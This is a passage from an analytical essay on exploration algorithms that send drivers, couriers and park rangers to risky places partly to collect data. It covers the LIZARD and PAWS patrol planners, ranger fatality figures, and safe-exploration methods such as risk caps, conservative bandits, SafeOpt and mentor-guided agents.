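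Telling workers that a job collects data doesn't make it safe. The glacier photographs advertised on RentAHuman were also an open request for data, and a worker who knows why someone wants a picture may still know nothing about the ice. Payment for each recording can also encourage people to hurry. But a worker who knows the purpose at least has a reason to ask about the danger, unlike a driver following a navigation app's route.

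### People's goals and software's choices

The table sorts the cases by who decided what.

| Case | Who chose the place or task | Who got the data | What the person knew | Risk measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's experiment | Researchers chose the roads to avoid; software chose the detours | Google | Google won't say whether it told drivers | No crash figures in Google's account |
| Waze's cupcakes | Company placed them; drivers decided whether to go | Waze | That unmapped roads earned points | None known |
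| Pokémon GO, 2016 | Company placed the rewards; players decided whether to go | Niantic | That it was a game | Crashes, by outside economists |
| Uber's test cars | Company | Uber | That it was a test | One fatal crash, investigated afterwards |
| Tesla's Project Rodeo | Company | Tesla | That late takeovers gave better data | No public figures |
| Chinese couriers | Software set the time limits under company rules | The platforms | The limit, but not how the software set it | Police casualty counts |
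| Paid recordings | Client sets the task; worker accepts it | Client | That the recording is the product | None known |

In the cases where gathering data was clearly a goal in itself, people had set that goal. Engineers at Uber and Tesla wanted test miles, Waze wanted a map, and Google's researchers wanted to measure traffic. In some of these cases software made the detailed choices, such as which detour a driver in Chicago would take, but it was following a plan written by people.

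The other possibility is that a learning system itself picks a more dangerous place for someone because of what it expects to learn there. None of these cases is a confirmed example of this. DoorDash's randomised test comes closest among the published systems, but its engineers scheduled the randomness. The remark attributed to Waze's president, if accurate, would be closer still, but it does not concern danger.

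The public record contains one second-hand report of a system sending people to places to gather information, and no documented injury from it. The lack of further reports is weak evidence that there are no other cases. Google published its experiment because it was research, and the Uber test became public because someone died. If a dispatch system sent one courier in fifty down an unlit road to improve its estimates, no paper would result, and in most weeks there would be no accident. Only the company's own logs would show why the system chose that route.

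## Ranger patrols and other dangerous fieldwork planned by algorithm

Companies rarely publish how their software picks a route, but conservation researchers have published detailed descriptions of their patrol-planning algorithms, along with the code. One of these algorithms would send park rangers to little-known places partly to gather data. The rangers search protected areas for snares, the wire loops that poachers set to catch animals, and they sometimes meet the poachers.

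### Two purposes for one patrol

*Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2021) gives each patrol the jobs of finding illegal activity now and collecting data to improve later predictions of where to look. Many parks have too few records to predict from. For example, Bajo Madidi in the Bolivian Amazon became a national park in 2019 with a serious illegal logging problem and no history of patrols.

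To see how much data a park would need, the researchers built a simulator from real poaching records and tested a planner that relies on past data and never explores. The planner needed six years of records to protect the ten most important of 100 places accurately. Few parks could use records that old. In *Generative AI Against Poaching*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) train their prediction model on at most three years of data, because changes in staffing, prices and land use make older records poor predictors.

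Xu and colleagues first planned to send patrols wherever the model was most uncertain, purely to gather information. Conservation experts told them that rangers didn't have time for this because they had to stop poaching and logging in the short term. That objection, which led to the dual mandate of gathering information and preventing poaching and logging, was about the animals and trees that would be lost in the meantime. The paper mentions no objection about danger to the rangers.

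### How LIZARD plans a patrol

The algorithm, LIZARD, divides a park into squares, typically one kilometre across, and gives each square an amount of patrol time. The amounts come from a short list, because a ranger can follow an instruction to spend 30 minutes somewhere but not 21.3634 minutes. If two teams can each patrol for five hours, the planner has ten hours to allocate.

With 100 squares and ten possible amounts of time, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations before the budget rules most of them out. LIZARD keeps one record for each square at each amount of time, 1,000 in all, and adds up the expected detections across squares, so it doesn't have to learn about each combination separately.

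Each record gets a score, which is the detection rate so far plus an exploration bonus of the upper-confidence-bound kind described earlier. LIZARD then uses similar places to lower scores that are too generous. For squares that get the same patrol time, the rule is

score of square i = min over u of [ own score of u + L × distance(i, u) ]

Here u runs over all the squares, including i. The distance measures how much two squares differ in features such as forest cover, slope and animal density, and L limits how fast the detection rate can change as those features change. Suppose that L is 1, the value used in the experiments, and that a well-patrolled square has a score of 0.25. An unvisited square at a distance of 0.1 from it can then score at most 0.35, when otherwise it would have gone to the top of the list because no one had visited it. LIZARD can therefore rule out some places without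 sending anyone there.

Finally, the algorithm chooses how long teams spend in each area to get the highest total score within the hours available. Suppose one team has four hours. A known hotspot scores 0.6 for four hours or 0.5 for two, and an unfamiliar valley scores 0.4 for two. Splitting the time equally gives 0.9, so the team visits both.

For their experiments, Xu and colleagues replaced the bonus in their proofs with a much smaller one, √(0.1/2n), where n is the number of visits. By day 500 this is about a fourteenth of the original. Suppose that rangers found poaching on 15 of 50 visits to one square and on 1 of 4 visits to another. Leaving similarity aside, the scores are

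familiar square: 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33

unfamiliar square: 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36

The patrol goes to the unfamiliar square, although the other square has the better record. This assignment has a data-collection motive under the definition used earlier.

LIZARD also counts all of a square's patrols from before the system was installed as a single visit. Otherwise, a long record at a good site would make rarely patrolled sites look attractive by comparison, and the first months of patrols could go to bad sites.

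### Results on Cambodian data

Xu and colleagues compared LIZARD with three other learning algorithms, using data from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. CUCB keeps a separate record for each square but does not use similarity. Zooming uses similarity but treats the whole patrol plan as one choice. MINION switches between a model trained on past data and a learner that does not use that data. In the table, a score of 0 is the result of a fixed plan based on about two months of records, and 100 is the best possible plan.

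| Squares and ranger teams | LIZARD | CUCB | Zooming | MINION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 squares, 1 team | 93.1 | 57.1 | −5.5 | −39.3 |
| 25 squares, 5 teams | 70.6 | 68.3 | 40.8 | −10.1 |
| 100 squares, 5 teams | 82.7 | 50.9 | −36.0 | −14.4 |
| 100 squares, 10 teams | 71.9 | 49.4 | −22.7 | −13.7 |

These are the scores at day 500, about a year and a half into the patrols. A negative score means the park would have done better to keep its fixed plan, so exploring badly can be worse than not exploring. LIZARD's lead was clearest early on. With 25 squares and one team, it had scored 79.5 by day 200, compared with 45.0 for CUCB.

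The researchers simulated these patrols rather than sending rangers on them. They trained a program on Srepok's records to estimate how likely rangers were to find poaching in each square, then treated the estimates as the truth. The simulated poachers also didn't change their behaviour in response to the patrols, though real ones probably would.

### What the reward leaves out

LIZARD earns one point for each square where a patrol detects poaching. The only limits on a plan are the hours available and the rule that each square gets one amount of time. Injury to rangers appears nowhere in the paper, including the objective, the constraints and the ethics statement. The ethics statement covers the value of rangers' expertise and the possibility of poachers getting hold of the algorithm.

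Rangers are sometimes killed at work. The International Ranger Federation's *World Ranger Day 2026* (2026) reports that 147 rangers in 40 countries died between 2025 and 2026, 29 percent of them by homicide and 22 percent because of wild animals. The federation's *Roll of Honour 2025* (2025) lists 174 deaths in the 12 months to May 2025. The International Ranger Federation (2025) attributed 36 percent of that year's deaths to fire, so the main cause can change from one year to the next.

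*Conservation Casualties* (Galliers, Cole and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,535 ranger deaths on duty from 2006 to 2021. Homicides and other felonies accounted for 42 percent. Transport accidents killed 239 rangers and wild animals killed 209, including 118 killed by elephants. The paper warns that many deaths went unrecorded, especially in the early years.

The Royal Foundation's *United for Wildlife marks World Ranger Day 2026* (2026) puts the number of rangers worldwide at about 286,000. On these figures, roughly one ranger in 2,000 died in the latest year. The estimate is crude, since some deaths go unreported and the two organisations may not count the same people as rangers. The published causes of death don't show whether software planned the patrol.

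LIZARD uses its data only to predict where patrols will find poaching, but some of the data could also help to predict danger. For Srepok, the features include elephant density, slope, and the distance to rivers, patrol posts and the international border. A manager might use them to judge where an elephant could attack someone or where an injured ranger would be far from help.

The reward favours squares where rangers keep finding poaching, which are also where they are likely to meet poachers. A planner that never explored would still send patrols there. Exploration might even make homicide less likely by sending rangers to squares that turn out to have no poachers. But those squares may be harder to cross or farther from a road, which could make falls, drownings and medical emergencies more likely or harder to survive. No one seems to have measured the overall effect.

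Other kinds of fieldwork differ in how well the location of the target predicts the danger. In a landmine survey, the mines are both the target and the danger, so a map of predicted mines also shows where surveyors are most at risk, and a planner could use it to send a machine in before people. When someone inspects houses for disease-carrying insects, the number of insects has little to do with the chance of falling off a ladder or meeting an aggressive dog, so a planner that only maximised insects found would have no information about either risk. Ranger patrols fall in between, because poaching records help to predict violence but not most accidents.

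Danger can distort patrol records. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019) point out in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* that rangers who hear a poacher in the distance may have to respond and miss the chance to record the snares they found. The data then understate poaching in that place.

### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* also describes field tests of the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, a system that predicts poaching and plans patrols. The researchers chose places that rangers had seldom patrolled, to find out whether the predictions worked where there was little data. They grouped these places by predicted poaching risk and didn't tell the rangers which group each place was in.

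The Ugandan test ran for five months in Murchison Falls National Park, in blocks two kilometres across. The Cambodian test, in Srepok, used blocks three kilometres across. The researchers excluded the half with the most past patrols and picked five blocks from each risk group. In December 2018, 72 rangers in teams of eight began patrolling there. The table shows how many of the one-kilometre squares they patrolled had signs of poaching.

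| Test | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | None |

The Ugandan results are weaker than they look, because rangers covered 269 kilometres in the high-risk areas but only 58 in the low-risk ones, and more searching finds more snares. Per 100 kilometres, they found poaching in 8.6 squares in the high-risk areas and 10.4 in the medium-risk ones. This comparison slightly understates the high-risk areas, since a second find in the same square didn't count. In the first Srepok trial, the distances were much closer, at 104, 111 and 84 kilometres, and the predictions still separated the groups clearly.

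Rangers had some discretion in both parks. In Uganda, they left out some of the chosen blocks because they didn't have the staff, and they spent more effort in the high-risk areas without having seen the labels. Xu, Gholami and colleagues take the extra effort as a sign that the predictions matched what the rangers already knew. In Cambodia, the park manager set criteria for the final blocks, including closeness to roads. Rangers were given the coordinates of each block's centre and asked to target the block on their patrols.

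The test included low-risk blocks to check the predictions, so the patrols there were meant to collect data. As in Google's routing experiment, the researchers, rather than the software, decided to collect it. Withholding the risk labels from rangers was good experimental practice, because they might otherwise have searched some blocks harder than others. But rangers would also want to know when a block probably has poachers in it. During the first month in Srepok, rangers confiscated a firearm and saw three groups of poachers, but caught none of them.

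That month rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with the usual 200 or 300. The increase doesn't show how much PAWS contributed, because there was no control group and the number of rangers had more than doubled since 2016.

The paper gives no injury figures, and a test of this size could hardly have detected a change in deaths. At the worldwide rate of one in 2,000 a year, the chance of any death among 72 rangers in four months is about 1.2 percent. If the chosen places were ten times as dangerous, the chance would be about 11 percent.

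### A planner that avoids uncertainty

The field tests covered only the predictions. PAWS also has a route planner, which the paper calls "risk-averse", meaning that it avoids uncertain predictions. It scores each square as

p − βpv

where p is the predicted chance of detecting poaching, v is the uncertainty of that prediction on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how much the uncertainty counts. With p at 0.4, v at 0.5 and β at 1, the score falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Unfamiliar places therefore lose points under this rule, while LIZARD's bonus adds points for them.

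The paper reports that the penalty increased snare detection by 30 percent on average. That figure comes from scoring plans made with and without the penalty using the penalised formula, which favours plans made with it. It is not an increase in the number of snares rangers collected.

If plans made with and without the penalty score about the same, better predictions would hardly improve the patrols, so there is little reason to send anyone to collect more data. The data is more valuable when the scores differ a lot.

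In Murchison Falls, the predictions were most uncertain in the south-east. Rangers had seldom patrolled there, partly because the area has few large mammals and no patrol posts. Neither reason suggests that poachers make it dangerous, but a ranger injured there could be far from help.

### Patrol software in 2025 and 2026

In 2020, the developers of PAWS built it into SMART, the software that many parks use to record patrols, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020). More than 800 protected areas already used SMART, but that figure doesn't show how many follow PAWS's predictions. The group behind SMART has also described a field test of PAWS at the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize.

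The best evidence that exploration has reached real patrols is a brief project description in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025). It describes a system, piloted in Africa and then deployed, whose routes adapt over time, "balancing exploration with known hotspots". The description doesn't give the share of patrol time spent exploring or explain what the rangers knew about the exploration.

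In August 2025, Kong and colleagues were planning pilots of a newer prediction model in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park. They too chose areas with little past patrolling and intended to hide the risk labels from rangers. They planned to keep patrol effort similar across the risk groups, which would fix the main weakness of the earlier Ugandan test but leave rangers less free to decide where to spend their time. They planned to measure success by snares found per kilometre and by whether the higher-risk groups produced more detections. The pilots could also record injuries and armed encounters with little extra work.

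In Thailand, a project is combining patrol records, camera-trap images and drone data on one platform, according to WWF Thailand's *Enhancing SMART Patrol through Real-Time Data Integration*. The African Wildlife Foundation's *Seeing the Unseen* describes control rooms in the Democratic Republic of Congo that receive patrol data in real time. Rangers could sometimes use a drone or camera to check an unfamiliar place before anyone goes there, and control-room staff who know where a team is can send help sooner. Drones are less useful for finding wire snares under dense vegetation.

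### The case for these patrols

Rangers know that the job is dangerous. In a survey cited by Galliers and colleagues, about 85 percent gave encounters with poachers as a reason. The same survey found that fewer than a quarter had training in basic first aid and emergency skills, and about half lacked adequate medical treatment when they needed it. A ranger who accepts the ordinary risks of patrolling hasn't necessarily agreed to go farther from help to improve a model.

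The researchers have also been open about the purpose of the data, stating it in the title of the LIZARD paper. But a ranger given only coordinates wouldn't know whether a square was listed for its snares or for its lack of records. Outside a blinded trial, the planner could print the reason beside each square, and the ranger could then say whether there was a good reason nobody went there.

The third argument is that better predictions will reduce danger later. In Srepok, rangers found nothing in the low-risk blocks, so they could spend less time there. This makes them safer only if they spend the saved hours somewhere less dangerous. LIZARD has a fixed budget of hours and a reward for finding poaching, so it would tend to move those hours to areas where poachers are more likely to be.

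Patrols could still make the park safer by driving poachers away. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that rangers rarely catch poachers and remove only about 10 percent of snares, so patrols may work mostly by deterrence. The researchers analysed seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda and found that more patrolling in a square predicted less poaching there the next month. But more patrolling in the surrounding squares predicted more poaching in that square, which suggests that some poachers moved to a neighbouring square instead of stopping.

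These patterns come from ordinary patrol records, so the second could arise partly because rangers already patrol near places where they expect trouble. If poachers do move, a later patrol may meet them in a square recorded as quiet. The planner in that paper wouldn't account for this, because its reward is the amount of wildlife left at the end.

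## How an algorithm can be made to limit the risk it imposes

Neither LIZARD, which plans patrols, nor any of the published dispatchers described earlier includes a measure of injuries. Engineers who send robots into dangerous places have had to account for losing them, because a wrecked robot is expensive and collects no more data. Their methods are a useful start for systems that direct people, although some of the reasoning holds only for machines.

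### Penalties and caps

Srivastava, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *When Information is Worth the Risk*, compared rules for choosing the path of a robot that maps hazards such as mines, fires and radiation. For each path, the software estimates the information gain I and the probability R that a hazard destroys the robot on the way. The three basic rules are

information alone: choose the path with the highest I

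penalty: choose the path with the highest I − ηR

cap: choose the path with the highest I among those with R ≤ δ

The number η (eta) is the amount of information that the certain loss of the robot would cancel out, and δ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of losing it.

Suppose one path offers 1.2 bits at a 5 percent risk and another offers 0.7 bits at a 1 percent risk. By information alone, the first path wins. With a penalty, the two score the same when 1.2 − 0.05η = 0.7 − 0.01η, so the switching point is

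η = (1.2 − 0.7) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 12.5

The software takes the riskier path below 12.5 and the safer one above it. At 12.5, it would accept up to an 8 percent risk of losing the robot for each bit of information.

A cap of 2 percent rules out the first path, however much it would reveal. But with only a cap, risks below the limit don't affect the choice, so the software would choose a path that yields 0.71 bits of information at a 1.9 percent risk over one that yields 0.70 bits at a 0.1 percent risk. A designer can avoid this by adding a penalty for risk that also applies below the cap.

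In the two-road example, the new road yields 0.97 bits and adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury, so the switching point is about 9,700, and a dispatcher with η at 12.5 would send the driver. If the dispatcher instead scores trips by value of information, the switching point depends on how many people will use the result. With 100 later trips, the net gain is 398 minutes, so the dispatcher avoids the road only if it counts a serious injury as worse than 398 / 0.0001 minutes, or about seven and a half years. With 10,000 later trips, that threshold rises to about 760 years. A fixed penalty therefore protects the first driver less as a company grows, while a cap protects her equally at any size.

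Srivastava and colleagues tested the rules in simulations on a 15-by-15 grid. In each run, the planner sent out a robot 40 times. If a hazard or a random breakdown stopped the robot, it made no more observations on that trip, and the next trip started from the base. The table shows average results, with information measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Rule | Information gained | Robots lost | Lost to hazards |
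|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone | 41.7 | 21.2 | 14.6 |
| Penalty, η = 2 | 38.9 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| Penalty, η = 2, small risks inflated | 18.5 | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Cap, δ = 35% | 8.2 | 10.0 | 1.3 |

The plain penalty reduced the information collected by about 7 percent and losses to hazards by 45 percent. The loss of information was small because a wrecked robot collects nothing more. In one run that the paper illustrates, the robot on the most informative path made only one of its eight planned observations, while the robot on a safer path made all eight. A second set of simulations, with more varied hazards, gave almost the same trade-off.

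Even a 35 percent cap on the risk of destroying the robot stopped most of the exploration. In the main experiment, one square in ten had a hazard, and a hazard destroyed the robot 70 percent of the time. If the software starts from those odds, each new square carries a 7 percent risk, so a path through six of them exceeds the cap.

The third row of the table uses a formula from the psychology of risk, which replaces a probability p with

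exp(−(−ln p)^α)

When α is below 1, the formula inflates small probabilities. The table uses an α of 0.8. Lowering it to 0.5 would give rare injuries more weight but shrink the relative differences between small risks. The software would treat a risk of 1 in 10,000 as 4.8 percent and a risk of 1 in 1,000 as 7.2 percent, so a road ten times as dangerous would incur a penalty only one and a half times as large. Raising η makes the software more cautious without obscuring that difference in danger.

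Losing 21 robots in 40 trips might be acceptable when mapping a minefield, and the paper is about places where it is unsafe to send people at all. Its settings therefore can't simply be reused for drivers or rangers. Part of the case for the penalty was that a surviving robot sends back more data. For a driver, that reason lasts only until her report arrives, and it hardly applies if another driver can take her place. She can also be hurt or robbed and still complete the trip, which would not count as a failure under R.

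### A floor under the total

A company may accept some losses from experiments but want a guarantee that they stay small. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give the example of a fictional company that wants to try new web pages but can't afford to be more than 10 percent below its usual revenue at any point. They require that, after every round t,

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

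where μ₀ is the average reward of the usual option and α is the share the company can afford to lose. Their algorithm picks an option by its upper confidence bound, then checks what would happen if all the options did as badly as the records allow. If the total could fall below the floor, it uses the usual option instead.

Suppose the known road gets drivers there on time in 90 percent of trips and α is 0.1, so the floor is 0.81 on-time arrivals per trip. Each trip on the known road adds 0.09 to a reserve. An untried road might never get drivers there on time, so a trip on it could use up 0.81 of the reserve. The dispatcher can therefore send the tenth driver to explore after nine trips on the known road. As records for the new road build up, its worst case improves and exploring it uses less of the reserve.

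Setting the floor requires knowing how good the usual option is, and *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) notes that a company normally has plenty of data on its existing strategy. The method also assumes that going back to the usual option always rebuilds the reserve. But *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that when actions have lasting effects, an experiment can lead to a state from which even the usual option does badly. For example, a driver stuck on a mountain track at night can't undo the trip by switching to the recommended route.

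The main problem for the people being directed is that the reserve is pooled. Nine drivers' good trips offset a tenth driver's bad one, which makes sense for revenue but doesn't protect the tenth driver. Suppose the known road injures one driver in 100,000 and the company allows total injuries to rise by 10 percent. After 100 ordinary trips, the dispatcher can send one driver down a road with an extra risk of 1 in 10,000. The average stays within the limit, although that driver faces 11 times the usual risk.

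A per-person risk budget prevents the dispatcher from repeatedly using the same driver. The software keeps a running total for each driver,

added risk so far + added risk of the next trip ≤ B

and assigns the trip only if the total stays within B. If B is 1 in 10,000 a year, one trip on the new road uses up a driver's whole allowance. Limits on radiation workers' yearly doses follow the same principle. But a personal budget spreads the danger without reducing it. A hundred drivers who explore once each can expect the same number of injuries as one driver who explores a hundred times. A company could also get more exploration by hiring more drivers, or a courier could use up a separate budget with each of three apps. The company would therefore need a limit on total risk as well, and the software would have to charge each trip at the highest risk the evidence allows. If it used a hopeful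 estimate, an unfamiliar road with no recorded injuries would cost nothing.

### Working outward from safe options

SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, sets a minimum for every single trial. It starts with at least one option known to be safe, and adds an untried option x′ once some safe option x satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

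Here ℓ(x) is the lowest plausible safety score for x, given its records, d measures how much the two options differ, L limits how fast the score can change with that difference, and h is the lowest acceptable score.

Suppose h is 0.8, L is 1, and a familiar road scores at least 0.9. SafeOpt can then try any road that differs from it by up to 0.1. If one of those roads turns out to score at least 0.88, SafeOpt can go up to 0.08 beyond it, and so on. Among the options it has accepted, it always tries the most uncertain one that might be the best or open up new options. LIZARD instead uses the same kind of similarity to lower scores that are too optimistic.

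Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an option below the minimum and comes close to the best option it can reach safely. It never reaches a better option if getting there requires trying options it can't show to be safe. They tested it on film ratings and on muscle responses in rats with spinal injuries, where bad electrode settings can be painful. A standard upper-confidence-bound method soon chose options below the minimum, while SafeOpt did so only very rarely. Both tests used existing data rather than new trials on people or rats.

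The proof requires an upper limit on how complicated the unknown safety function can be. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently cannot derive this limit from what they normally know. They add that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the proven safety margins with a rule of thumb, which voids the guarantee. In their simulations, guessing the limit and using a rule of thumb both led to unsafe trials. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that setting the limit too high, out of caution, can leave the algorithm stuck at its starting point.

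Fiedler and colleagues propose a version that relies only on L and a limit on measurement error. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the missing number from data. Physics may determine L for a machine, but it is hard to see what would determine it for a city, where a safe street can be next to a dangerous one and a road can be fine up to a missing bridge.

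SafeOpt also needs each trial to measure how safe the option was, as a film rating or a muscle response does. A trip that ends without an injury reveals very little about the road's safety, because nearly all trips end that way even on a dangerous road.

### How many safe trips are enough

If the true risk per trip is p, the chance of n trips without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for medical trials:

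upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The risk could still be as high as 26 percent after ten safe trips, and as high as 1 percent after 300. The same formula gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 trips for a risk below 1 in 10,000.

A road that meets the standard could easily fail this test. If its true risk is 1 in 10,000, the 30,000 trips will cause three injuries on average and have a 5 percent chance of causing none. If its true risk is 1 in 100,000, the chance of no injuries is still only 74 percent. A single injury raises the number of trips required to about 47,000.

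The research institute RAND did the same calculation for self-driving cars. It found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

The records have to be complete and relevant. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a result of zero. If a dispatcher drops unfinished trips from its log, a record of 30,000 safe trips may be missing crashes. Drug-safety researchers also apply the rule to each subgroup separately, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Daytime car trips provide little evidence about the risk of cycling the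 same road at night.

Caps on risk are hard to apply to places with little data, where they matter most. Suppose a dispatcher may not send anyone where the risk could exceed 1 in 10,000. If it must show that a place meets the cap using only past trips there, it can never send a first driver anywhere. If it uses the average injury rate so far, or the optimistic estimate of an upper-confidence-bound rule, a place with no recorded injuries passes immediately.

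Other evidence has to fill the gap. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list in December 2025, criticises RAND's approach for ignoring everything about a car except its accident-free miles, and asks how much those miles add to what was known before. Similarly, a dispatcher could start from the records of similar roads. If these justify as much confidence as 20,000 safe trips would, another 10,000 safe trips would meet the standard. But the comparison would be misleading if local drivers avoid the new road for a reason that isn't in the data.

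### Agents that are certain to try everything

The same arithmetic limits any system designed to learn everything. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that are guaranteed to eventually do as well as anyone could from the position they have reached, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They assumed that the true environment has no "heaven", a course of action with rewards that stay close to the maximum forever.

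Under that assumption, they proved that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to cause it. The title refers to the agent's own destruction, but the theorem also covers the death of a person the agent directs, which will happen if the agent keeps the ability to cause it.

The first step of the proof shows that the agent must keep trying every plan. If it tried some plan only a limited number of times, everything it had seen would also be consistent with a world in which one more try would bring maximum rewards forever, and the guarantee has to hold in that world too. The second step shows that repeated tries eventually cause the event. If each try has at least a fixed chance ε of causing it, the probability that it never happens is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ after n tries, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If the event is a death and ε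 is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one death within 30,000 tries.

The theorem doesn't limit how long it takes for an injury to occur, and with an ordinary dispatcher it could take a very long time. Suppose a dispatcher uses the textbook upper confidence bound to choose between a district that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.5. It never entirely stops sending people to the worse district, but it sends them there only about 170 times in its first million trips. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per trip, those 170 trips carry about a 1.7 percent chance of an injury.

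An agent can also avoid the result by giving up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises expected reward may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, so it may never find a better option. A dispatcher whose objective includes a term for harm would similarly have to leave some roads untested.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent acts on its own when it uses what it has already learned. When it explores, the mentor chooses the action, and it explores more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero.

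Mentee was tested on a simulated grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 percent chance of being a trap that carried a large permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and moved at random among the other squares. Mentee handed control to the mentor for about 7 percent of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. It also earned more than three agents with the strong guarantee or a slightly weaker one, which explored until they fell into traps. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a related design in which a human mentor takes over for whole episodes. For a dispatcher, an episode might be a whole shift.

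For roads, the mentor could be an experienced local driver. Cohen and colleagues think that a mentor may avoid some very dangerous actions because they are unfamiliar, without being able to recognise them as dangerous. The software may therefore protect people better by asking the driver "Which way would you go?" than by asking "Is this road all right?" A mentor at a desk in another city would protect them much less, and would not run the risk herself. Even with a good mentor, only the exploration is safe, and the agent can still cause harm if it acts alone based on a mistaken estimate that it has learned enough.

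In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how often an agent needs to ask for help. They assume that the agent never observes the probability of a catastrophe, and they score it by its chance of getting through every round without one. This is much stricter than scoring it by average safety per round. If each trip is 99.99 percent safe, the chance of 10,000 trips without an injury is only 37 percent.

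"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" shows that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

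*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that also have to earn a reward. The guarantee may take a long time to become useful. For a dispatcher that compares places on five features, the bound on total regret grows as the number of trips to the power 11/12. Making a thousand times as many trips would reduce the bound on average regret per trip by only 44 percent. The actual regret could be much smaller than the bound.

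### Getting the information another way

An algorithm imposes less risk if it can get information without sending anyone on an exploratory trip. Before sending a driver down the new road, the dispatcher could call the highway authority. If the answer is right four times out of five, the call alone saves each later driver 2 of the 4 minutes that perfect knowledge would save, as calculated earlier for equally unreliable information. The first trip is then worth half as much as before, because it can save each later driver only the other 2 minutes.

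The call can also remove the conflict of interest between the first driver and everyone else. If the authority reports that the road is fast, the drive's expected time falls to about 25.5 minutes. The first driver then saves time on average by taking the road, so the dispatcher would send her even if it couldn't keep the data. She would still face the unmarked hazards, unless the authority knew about those too.

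Existing records can do the same for injuries. If four delivery companies each had 7,500 injury-free trips on a road, their combined records could show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. One company's records could only show that it is below 1 in 2,500. Police and hospital records could reveal crashes that a dispatcher's log leaves out. The known ways to explore safely that Cohen and colleagues list also include simulation, learning from demonstrations, and going only where the agent can probably get back. Under the last of these, a driver's first trip could go only as far as a place to turn round.

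A drone or robot can check whether a bridge is standing or a slope has collapsed, and losing it hurts no one unless it falls on somebody. It would be less useful for learning where couriers get robbed or whether a dog is loose in a yard, because people may treat a machine differently.

Volunteers know they are exploring, but their results may not apply to everyone. People who offer to try a mountain road are probably more confident drivers than average, and perhaps better ones. If their risk is half that of other drivers, 30,000 safe trips by volunteers show only that the risk to other drivers is below 1 in 5,000.

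Raghavan and colleagues' result, described at the start, means that a dispatcher may not need to explore deliberately if its users differ enough. In the two-road example, the new road is 2 minutes slower on average. Suppose this difference varies with a standard deviation of 3 minutes because drivers start from different places. The new road is then faster for about one driver in four, and there is about a 95 percent chance that at least one of the first ten drivers takes it for her own benefit.

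That calculation leaves out the risk of injury. If the dispatcher treats the extra risk as equal to a 3-minute delay, the new road is the better choice for only about one driver in 21, and the chance that at least one of the first ten takes it falls to 39 percent. The system still learns about the road, but only once a driver gains enough from the trip to justify her own risk.

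## When the information justifies the risk to a person

A driver can take the risk of an unfamiliar road for her own sake if she gains enough from it, but when most of the gain goes to other people, someone has to decide whether that gain justifies the danger to her.

In the two-road example with 1,000 later trips, saving 4 minutes on each later trip and losing 2 on the first gives a net gain of 3,998 minutes. If gains and losses add up, the first driver should accept the extra 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious injury as long as the injury is less bad than losing about 40 million minutes, or 76 years. Almost any injury is less bad than that, so the driver should accept the risk even though no later driver saves more than 10 minutes on a trip. Under one rival theory, the threshold is about 14 days.

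### Adding up gains and losses

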